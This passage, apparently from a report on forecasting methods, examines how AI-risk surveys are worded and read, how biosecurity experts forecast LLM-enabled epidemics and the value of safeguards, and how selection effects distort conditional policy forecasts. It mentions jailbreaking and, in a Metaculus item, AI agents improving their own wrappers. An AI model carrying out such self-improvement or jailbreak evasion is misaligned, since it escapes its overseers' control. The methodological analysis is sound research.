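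Forecasts can differ widely between two similar questions. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two events should happen at about the same time. AI progress since then has made both dates poor guides to current opinion, but the 69-year gap still suggests that wording can strongly affect forecasts. It doesn't show whether the researchers pictured different events or reasoned differently about the same one.

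Long descriptions leave gaps too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in concrete terms. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers and robots can assist in any home or factory. The descriptions stop at 2030, but the researchers also asked for forecasts of the economy in 2050. One economist assumed that AI would reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. Another expected AI to plateau and doubted that systems based on language models could ever reach that level. Both assumptions fit the descriptions, so the two economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow progress were about very different technologies.

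### How to find out what respondents pictured

The easiest check is a *think-aloud interview* before the survey, in which someone reads the question and says whatever goes through their mind while answering it. The interviewer mostly listens, because explaining the question would hide any misreading. The MIT team tested its severity scale this way with six experts and adjusted the thresholds. It had set the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but learned during testing that some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the top of the category below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls into no category. Researchers should repeat the interviews after changing the text, since a correction can introduce a new ambiguity.

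Six interviews are enough to find common misreadings but not rare ones. If 30% of respondents would misread a phrase, the chance that none of six randomly chosen interviewees does so is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If 10% would misread it, the chance of missing the problem is about 53%.

The most direct method during the survey is to ask respondents which measures they assumed. They should give their forecast first, because listing measures beforehand could change what they picture. An open text box should come before any checklist, since a checklist may suggest measures they had not considered. Some people will construct an explanation for a number they gave by instinct, so the lists are better for detecting large differences between respondents than for reconstructing how each one reached an answer.

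*Comprehension checks* test whether respondents have understood the text. A useful check for the approval rule is "May a company release its model if the office has not replied after a year?" The answer is no, and anyone who gets it wrong is forecasting for a weaker law. Researchers can show these respondents the relevant sentence and let them revise their forecasts. Removing them instead could bias the panel, for example if people with little time also tend to hold different views about AI. These checks cannot detect a respondent who understood the law but assumed a disaster that the scenario doesn't mention, so researchers also need placebo questions.

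Contradictory answers can also reveal that a respondent misread a scenario. Karger and colleagues checked whether each participant's scenario probabilities added up to one and whether their forecasts for the separate scenarios were consistent with their overall forecast. They invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them. A policy survey could run similar checks. If someone puts the risk at 4%, 8% and 12% under three named laws, but at 15% if Congress passes one of the three, they have made an error or have a fourth law in mind.

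Researchers can also randomly assign respondents to groups that read different wordings. Differences between the groups then reflect the effects of the wording plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for political scientists. One group might read "a strict licensing law" and the other the full text of the approval rule. If the forecasts differ clearly, the short phrase is not a substitute for the full text.

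Noise is a serious limitation in expert surveys. Suppose researchers split 60 experts into two groups of 30, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real difference of 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Similar averages don't prove that everyone read the wordings the same way, because the effects of different readings can cancel out. Researchers can first test wordings on a larger group of non-specialists, though specialists may read technical terms differently.

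*Anchoring vignettes* help when respondents use the same word for different things. Everyone rates the same short descriptions on the same scale, for example how strict each of these fictional countries is with AI companies, from 1 to 5:

- Arland publishes voluntary guidelines.
- Borland makes companies hire outside auditors.
- Corland forbids any release without government approval.

If one respondent gives Borland a 5 and another gives it a 2, they probably mean different policies by "strict rules". Researchers can use these ratings to interpret the forecasts, or as evidence that they need to drop the word "strict". The method depends on everyone picturing Borland the same way, so the descriptions have to be more precise than the word being tested.

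Finally, researchers can use sub-questions to split a forecast into parts. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack under the approval rule at 4% and another at 7%. The researchers then ask both for the chance that companies comply fully, and for the risk with and without full compliance.

| | Chance of full compliance | Risk with full compliance | Risk without it | Overall risk |
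|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 30% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 7% |

The experts agree about how well the rule works and disagree only about whether companies will obey it. If the question left compliance to their judgement, the disagreement is real, and evidence from other industries might help to settle it. But Expert 1 may have misread the question as requiring nearly full compliance. Researchers should therefore also ask whether the 90% was the expert's own estimate or what they thought the question told them to assume.

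### Measuring where disagreement comes from

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether experts disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about AI progress. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

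Each participant gave a probability for each of the three progress scenarios. They also gave low, central and high forecasts of outcomes such as economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each forecast, then worked out what each person must believe about growth if progress is not rapid. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects average growth of 4% in that scenario and 2.6% overall, must expect (2.6 − 0.2 × 4) / 0.8, or 2.25%, otherwise.

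The researchers then combined the distributions and divided their total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table compares this example with the economists' real forecasts for growth to 2030 and for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050.

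| Source of variance | Imaginary pair | Growth to 2030 | Labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

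The imaginary forecasters disagree more about whether rapid progress will happen than about its effects, while the real economists disagree more about the effects. Disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that the dispute is mainly about economics. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen.

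The result depends on participants having read the scenarios the same way. Each scenario combined progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas. If one economist pictured capable robots and another pictured only capable software, the method would count the gap between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge this but think the effect was limited. Participants who departed from the descriptions in their written reasons mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

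The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about outcomes. The economists differed widely on the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers running from about 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so combining them can explain only a small part of the 16.1%. Misreadings would have to account for nearly all of that figure to reverse the main finding, so the finding is probably right for growth, though the exact split is less reliable.

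Researchers could adapt the design to policies by replacing the progress scenarios with the audit rule, the approval rule and the growth limit. They would first ask respondents to forecast the risk under a short phrase such as "strict AI rules". Respondents would then say how much weight they had given to each of the three policies, or to something else. Finally, they would forecast the risk under each policy, stated in full. Researchers would then have the weights and separate forecasts that the MIT study did not collect, and could distinguish disagreement about what the phrase means from disagreement about what the policies would do.

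If the aim is to predict which law Congress will pass, the weights become the probability that each law passes. Respondents may disagree about these probabilities for good reasons, and clearer wording should not eliminate that disagreement.

The calculation also needs to change when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. If the average forecast of a catastrophe is 4%, the total variance is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the differences between them account for only 0.0004 of that, about 1%, even though some experts put the risk twice as high as others do. The researchers should leave out the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens and compare only the two kinds of disagreement. They can use all four parts for quantities such as annual losses from cybercrime.

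Karger and colleagues' survey also includes a sub-question that can test one way a policy might work. One of the survey's six detailed policies was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend about 0.4% of GDP a year on improving AI. Some economists thought this would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, while others thought public money would just replace private investment. The researchers asked participants for the probability of each progress scenario if the project went ahead, so analysts can check whether people who expect faster growth also expect faster AI progress.

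For all six policies, participants were told to ignore the political conditions under which each might be adopted. This is sensible, but it somewhat resembles the reassurance in the democracy experiment that the situation was general, and that reassurance did not work. A few placebo questions would show whether participants managed to ignore those conditions.

### Whether discussion removes misreadings

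Organisers of a Delphi study might reply that they need none of this, because experts correct one another between rounds. Saeri and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that the method reduces "artificial disagreement", since experts who misunderstood a definition can revise their answers in a later round.

Reading colleagues' comments probably helps experts correct a misreading when the text gives a clear answer. An expert who thought a catastrophe began at $10 billion in losses could learn from a comment that the threshold was $100 billion. Comments help less when the text leaves the matter open. After three rounds, the answers on AI welfare were still too inconsistent to include in the main results. Comments could not add a harm that was missing from the scale. They also could not settle which measures counted as "pragmatic mitigations", because the organisers had chosen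 not to specify any. Pre-filling each expert's earlier answers also made it easy to leave a misreading uncorrected.

Discussion can also lead a panel to misread a question in the same way. Suppose a government wants to know about a cap on computing power, but the question says only "strict rules" and most of the panel's comments mention compulsory testing. Experts who had pictured a cap may then assume the question means testing. If they do, the forecasts will move closer together, but they will be about testing rather than the cap the government is considering.

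Researchers could test the objection by randomly splitting the experts into three groups after the first round. One group would see only the other experts' numbers, another would see the numbers and comments, and the third would see the numbers and a written clarification from the organisers. In the first and last rounds, all three groups would list the measures they had assumed and answer the same placebo questions. If discussion clears up misreadings, the lists should converge more in the group that saw comments than in the group that saw only numbers. If the clarification works just as well, the organisers can put it in the original question and leave the later rounds for arguments about what the policy would do.

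## AI risk forecasts that name their conditions

Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute state their conditions more clearly than the MIT study did. In a survey on biosecurity, the institute asked experts to assume particular safeguards, so a government could base part of a decision about safeguards on the results. In the 2026 survey of its LEAP panel, it asked panelists to assume slow or rapid AI progress. Those results mostly show how much depends on the speed of progress.

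### What the biosecurity experts forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of these experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most of the rest knew only biosecurity. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished. Everyone first gave a forecast with no conditions, then forecasts for a range of scenarios about what LLMs might be able to do.

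| What the experts assumed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguard forecast assumes the influenza scenario, so the safeguards' effect is the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, or 0.85 percentage points. Measuring from the better-known 1.5% figure would overstate the effect, because the experts who answered 0.4% were not assuming the virology result. On these medians, the new capability adds 0.95 points of risk, and the safeguards remove about nine tenths of that.

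Experts forecast a slightly higher risk given the test score (1.5%) than given that half of non-experts could make a live virus (1.25%). With only 46 experts, this difference could easily be chance. Experts may also have taken the test score as a sign that AI could help with much more than influenza. If so, they were forecasting for a wider set of abilities than the question mentioned, just as people who read about a democracy assumed it was rich.

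The −0.85 figure is the difference between two medians, which can differ from the effect that a typical expert expects. Suppose the safeguards lead three experts to lower their forecasts from 0.2% to 0.1%, from 1.25% to 1%, and from 5% to 0.4%. The medians are again 1.25% and 0.4%, but the median reduction is 0.25 percentage points and the average reduction is 1.65. If the safeguards had to reduce the risk by at least half a point to be worth adopting, the average reduction would meet that threshold but the median would not. The same experts gave both forecasts in the biosecurity study, so researchers can calculate each expert's reduction and publish the spread.

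### What the safeguards would require

The Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions two safeguards in its key findings: measures by AI companies against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Later, the post describes the safeguards more fully, adding that frontier models must have closed weights and that "major economies" impose the screening requirement.

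Closed weights may be the hardest part of this package to achieve. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers and remove its protections, and no government can recall the copies. Measures against jailbreaking therefore do little about a model whose weights are public.

The description doesn't specify which governments would require closed weights, which matters because Chinese companies publish the weights of some very capable models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, scored 76.9%. Two closed American models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, scored 73.2% and 64.8%. A closed-weights law that applied only in the United States would have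 left attackers with free access to DeepSeek-R1, which did better on this test than either of the closed models.

Suppose experts would put the risk at 0.4% if every country with advanced AI companies required closed weights, and at 1% if only the United States did, compared with a baseline of 1.25%. Congress controls only American law, so the relevant reduction for its vote is 0.25 percentage points, not 0.85.

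The order of events matters too. The experts had to assume that AI had already enabled many non-experts to synthesize influenza. If a model with open weights did this, closing the weights of later models would not take the ability away, whereas the developer of a closed model could still add protections. An expert who imagined an open model would therefore expect much less from the safeguards than one who imagined a closed model.

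The effectiveness of screening also depends on how many companies take part. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA providers need to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage can work partly because an attacker who does not know which companies screen may decide not to try. "Major economies" could cover more or less than 80% of providers, depending on which countries a respondent had in mind. The published description also does not specify the level of compliance.

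American policy falls short of the survey's condition. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that executive orders from Presidents Biden and Trump made federal funding conditional on using providers that screen. It calls for a law that makes screening mandatory and for matching rules in other countries. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends extending the requirement to private-sector orders, verifying customers and requiring reports of orders that fail the checks. A future survey could use these details to define the screening law more precisely.

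The 0.4% forecast is for all the safeguards together, so a government can't use it to decide whether to adopt one of them alone. Suppose screening alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.6%, and the model safeguards alone would lower it to 0.7%. Those reductions of 0.65 and 0.55 percentage points add up to 1.2, but together the safeguards would remove only 0.85 because each would stop some of the same attacks. Once a country has screening, the model safeguards would remove just 0.2 points more. A government that already screens orders should weigh that 0.2-point reduction against the losses from closing model weights, including the research and products that open models make possible.

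### What the benefit might be worth

Cutting the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points would save an average of 850 lives a year. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, this is worth $8.5 billion a year. The benefit could be much larger, since 100,000 deaths is the minimum for an epidemic to count. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million deaths, the benefit would be 25 times as large.

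These sums also assume that the influenza scenario comes true. If a government thinks the scenario has a 20% chance of happening by 2028, and that the safeguards achieve nothing otherwise, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.85, or 0.17 percentage points. That is worth $1.7 billion at the minimum death toll. Screening would probably achieve something in the other 80% of cases, because it can also stop attackers who don't use AI. To show how much, the survey would need a forecast with the safeguards but without the new capability.

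A government could reasonably conclude from the study that many specialists expect a strong international package to undo most of the added danger. That is a good reason to estimate what the package would cost and to ask specialists about each part separately. The study does not show that a screening law in one country would lower the risk to 0.4%.

### A capability that arrived early

The median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute's research with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

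Consider an expert whose answers matched the medians, with a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test. The overall forecast has to be an average of the worlds where AI passes and where it does not:

0.3 = q × 1.5 + (1 − q) × p

Here q is the chance that AI passes in time and p is the risk if it does not. Since p cannot be negative, this expert's forecasts imply that q is at most 0.2. If the expert learned that a model had met the condition, they should raise their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless the news also changed their view of what the test measures.

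A later survey gives some idea of whether forecasters made such a change. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, after a research nonprofit approached the institute in August 2025. The median risk forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the outcome was defined more broadly to also include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

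Since this was a separate survey, the result doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. The new panel may have been less worried from the start, or some of its members may not have heard about the test. They may also have decided that, because AI passed the test five years early, the test was a poor measure of how useful AI is in a laboratory. Asking the same people again after a condition comes true would help distinguish these explanations and show whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would.

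Forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely about the risk. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, safeguards that eliminated the risk would save an expected five lives a year at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the share of attacks that screening would stop and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

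### Test scores and laboratory skill

Active Site, the nonprofit that had approached the institute, was running a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 participants attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use LLMs that were available in the summer of 2025. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

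Forecasters had expected a clear benefit. Their median predictions were 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

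LLMs may still have helped novices in the trial. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the LLM group did better on four of five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers found a much clearer benefit on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Novices with LLMs consistently beat novices who could only search the internet, and beat trained experts on several tests.

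AI passed a troubleshooting test years before most forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than forecasters had expected. Both results describe models from 2025, and today's are far more capable, but the contrast still matters for choosing conditions. A test score is quick to check, but forecasters have to judge how well it reflects real ability. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the danger, but this one took eight weeks, and newer models had come out by the time anyone could use the result.

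Parry and colleagues avoided some of the guesswork by asking about the results of future trials. The median forecast for 2028 was 0.7% if 25% of an LLM group and 5% of an internet-only group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks. The second figure is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The trial did not involve influenza, but the similarity suggests that the earlier figure was not peculiar to one panel.

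The forecasters doubted that such results would come soon, expecting 7% of an LLM group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A government that accepted these estimates would give the influenza scenario little weight. But the virology test gives governments good reason to prepare for the possibility that the estimates are too low.

### Forecasting the steps instead of the total

Righetti tried another way of connecting a trial result to an epidemic, using a six-part model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. The parts include how many people might try, how many would have the skills, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. He assumed that a trial finds 10% more science graduates able to synthesize a virus such as influenza, and that experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

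Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, this would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges were 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

The overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty comes from parts that are the same or similar in both scenarios, such as how often an attack becomes an epidemic. If attacks became epidemics twice as often as he assumed, both risks would double and their ratio would stay the same. A survey should therefore ask each person for a range for the policy contrast itself, since it can't be calculated from separate ranges for the two risks.

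Splitting a forecast into separate steps also makes it easier to predict what a safeguard would do. Screening mainly affects how many attempts the authorities stop. Suppose they stop one third of attempts now and would stop two thirds with screening. The share that gets through would fall from two thirds to one third, so the risk would halve if nothing else changed. A forecaster with no idea whether the annual risk is 0.005% or 1% might still be able to estimate that share, perhaps using tests of existing screening systems.

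Weaknesses in the model's inputs carry over to its results, and large errors in several steps multiply. Experts also become less certain as a scenario moves further from existing technology. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts' estimates of risk from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies had longer tails when the assumed AI capabilities were greater. Estimates from LLMs simulating the experts did not show this pattern, so researchers who replace a panel with LLMs could miss how uncertain the panel would have been.

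### Slow and rapid AI progress

The LEAP forecasts of 2% and 10% were for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the median expert's forecasts for two earlier dates.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
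| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

Experts thus believe that the pace of progress over a few years is a strong indicator of the danger for the rest of the century. Less than an eighth of the 8-point difference appears by 2030, and half appears after 2050. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would become this large, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first.

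An approval office or an international agreement may take years to set up, so a government that waits until AI progress is clearly rapid may have too little time. A government could instead draft the laws and train the inspectors now, and decide which signs of rapid progress would bring the rules into force.

The same figures cannot show which rules to choose. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress and a 60% chance of slow progress, ignoring anything in between. Its forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2%. It is considering two policies:

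- A cap on computing power would lower the chance of rapid progress to 30%. The risk would then be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4%.
- A testing law would not affect the pace but would lower the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 7%. The overall risk would be 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.0%.

The testing law looks better, but if the cap lowered the chance of rapid progress to 20%, the risk would be 3.6% and the cap would be better. The ranking depends on the assumed effects of the two policies, and the survey did not ask about either.

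Even the chance of rapid progress is hard to establish. According to an earlier LEAP report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute changed the wording of its report in response. The two quantities can differ widely. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing almost no chance that a majority will choose it. An expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it, and otherwise expects no one to, would give the same answer.

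The phrase "caused by AI" is also open to interpretation. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Experts who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it would be so involved in everything else that it would play some part in almost any catastrophe, while those who attributed a smaller share treated the other dangers as separate. If both sides in a nuclear war relied on AI for advice, one expert might count the war as caused by AI and another might not. The forecast for catastrophes from any cause is safer to use in policy decisions, because it includes such a war either way.

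Policies can also reduce one danger from rapid progress while increasing another. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Experts who expected more countries to do so pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. A law that put the most advanced models under government control might make an accidental catastrophe less likely but give a future authoritarian government more power. To compare this law with a testing law, forecasters would have to estimate both outcomes under each.

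The calculation for the computing cap also assumed that slowing AI progress by law would lower the risk to 2%, the experts' estimate for slow progress. But the experts may have been picturing progress that slowed because AI proved hard to improve. If companies could build much more powerful systems but a cap prevented them, the danger might return as soon as a government repealed the cap or a company evaded it.

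## Why risk given a policy differs from the policy's effect on risk

A forecast that assumes a strict AI law has passed may reflect the events that led to the law as well as the law's effects. This selection effect can make a useful policy look harmful.

Karger and colleagues use Covid-19 to illustrate the problem. Organisers might ask forecasters to predict the American death toll if the government requires masks for at least three months and if it doesn't, then take the difference as the effect of the mandate. But a government is most likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster convinced that masks save lives could therefore predict more deaths with the mandate than without it, and both predictions could be accurate.

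### Observing a policy and imposing it

In causal inference, P(Y|X) is the probability of Y for someone who learns that X has happened, while P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. When Y is a catastrophe and X is an AI law, P(Y|do(X)) describes the *policy counterfactual*, which is what would happen if a government chose to enact the law, with everything before that choice unchanged.

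*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) explains the difference with the example of a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the weather by doing so. To predict the effect of turning it on, Galles and Pearl delete the part of their model that makes the sprinkler depend on the season, set the sprinkler to "on" and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

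The same step works for a law. Let z stand for a possible history before the decision, such as one with a serious AI accident. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z)

The two formulas use the same risks and differ only in the weights. In P(Y|X), histories that make the law more likely get more weight. In P(Y|do(X)), each history keeps the probability it had before anyone knew whether the law would pass. The second formula is correct only if the histories cover everything that affects both the law's chances and the risk.

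### The warning incident

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, such as an AI-assisted attack that fails but frightens the public. The table gives the chance that a government then adopts a safety policy, and the risk of a later catastrophe with and without the policy.

| History | Chance of this history | Chance of the policy | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
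| Incident | 20% | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| No incident | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The policy lowers the risk in both rows. The probability that an incident occurs and the government then adopts the policy is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, and the probability of adoption without an incident is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Two thirds of the cases with the policy therefore include an incident, so the risk given adoption is 2/3 × 6% + 1/3 × 1%, or about 4.3%. Only about 5% of the cases without the policy include an incident, so the risk given no adoption is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 2.4%.

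If the government instead imposes the policy whatever happens, the chance of an incident is still 20%. The risk is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.0%. If the government rules the policy out whatever happens, the risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%.

| | With the policy | Without the policy | Policy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the government did | 4.3% | 2.4% | +1.9 points |
| Deciding what it does | 2.0% | 3.6% | −1.6 points |

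A legislator who subtracted one conditional forecast from the other would reject a policy that helps in every case, because the worlds that adopt it were more dangerous to begin with. Without the policy, their risk would have been 7.3%, compared with 2.4% in the other worlds. This selection effect of 4.9 points comes entirely from the incidents. The policy lowers risk in the adopting worlds by 3 points, and the remaining difference of 1.9 points looks like harm caused by the policy.

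The more readily a government responds to danger by adopting a policy, the worse the policy looks in conditional forecasts. If the government adopted the policy after only a third of incidents, both conditional forecasts would be close to 3.3%, and the policy would seem to have no effect. If incidents didn't influence its decision, the conditional forecasts would be 2.0% and 3.6%, the same as the causal ones.

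The correct contrast of −1.6 points applies to a government that must commit now, before it knows whether there will be an incident. A government that can wait will know which row of the table applies, and the policy lowers risk by 4 points if there has been an incident and by 1 point if there hasn't. If the policy must lower risk by at least 2 points to be worth adopting, a government that can wait should adopt it only after an incident.

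### How selection distorts conditional forecasts

Prices in *conditional prediction markets* have the same fault. Traders in these markets bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a stated condition occurs. The blogger Dynomight (2022) argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that such markets share the weaknesses of observational studies, which compare people who happened to take a drug with people who didn't. In one example, a climate treaty has no effect on emissions, but voters demand it once rising emissions have changed the climate in frightening ways. Traders would then correctly expect higher emissions if the treaty becomes law.

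In this example the outcome causes the policy, which a question writer can prevent by counting only outcomes that come after the policy decision. The question about the approval rule for advanced AI does this, since Congress would have to pass the law by June 2027 and attacks count only from January 2028. But the dates don't rule out a hidden cause of both the policy and the harm. In 2022 a play-money prediction market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and its prices implied 5.4% if NATO did not. Dynomight thinks the zone itself probably explains the gap, because it could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. However, declaring a zone would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might do other dangerous things.

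Selection can also make a policy look better than it is. *Futarchy Is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026), an essay against letting markets choose policies, describes a hypothetical proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. Approval would suggest that the economy was strong enough to afford such waste, so forecasts of national welfare could be higher with the statue than without it. Conversely, a bailout might help the economy but could look harmful, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was close.

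An AI version of the bull might be an international declaration on AI safety that nobody intends to act on. Suppose there is an even chance that the United States and China will be on good terms. If they are, the risk of a catastrophe is 2% and they sign the declaration with probability 0.8. If they aren't, the risk is 6% and they sign with probability 0.2. The risk given a declaration is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2.8%, and the risk without one is 5.2%. The declaration therefore appears to reduce risk by 2.4 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

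Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, recommends testing a method by assuming that the choice has no effect and checking whether the method gives an answer of zero. The post's example is an invented presidential election with seven equally likely states of the world. North Korea attacks the United States in two of them, whoever wins. One candidate wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and the other wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional risks are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, although the election makes no difference to the risk. Researchers can test a question similarly before they send it out, by asking what a forecaster would answer if they thought the approval rule was useless. If the forecaster would still give different risks with and without the rule, the question needs rewording.

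### The 2023 Metaculus workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, ran a two-day forecasting exercise that covered both halves of the warning-incident example. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. The forecasts reflect how participants saw AI soon after GPT-4 came out and are now mainly of historical interest.

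Some questions asked how an incident would change the odds of a policy. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if none did. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to lead a head of state or senior official in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Participants repeatedly argued that such a disaster could win support for policies that had seemed politically impossible.

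Other questions were about how a policy would change the odds of a dangerous development. One was whether AI agents would start improving their own "wrappers", the software that lets a language model act as an agent. The median forecast was 90% without restrictions on the interfaces (APIs) through which programs call a model, and 67% with them. Metaculus concluded that people worried about self-improving agents could have a high impact by raising the chance of these restrictions.

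That conclusion treats the 23-point gap as the effect of the restrictions, but by the participants' own reasoning, the gap may understate that effect. If governments mostly restrict APIs after a frightening incident, and such an incident is a sign that agents are close to improving themselves, then the worlds with restrictions were more dangerous to begin with.

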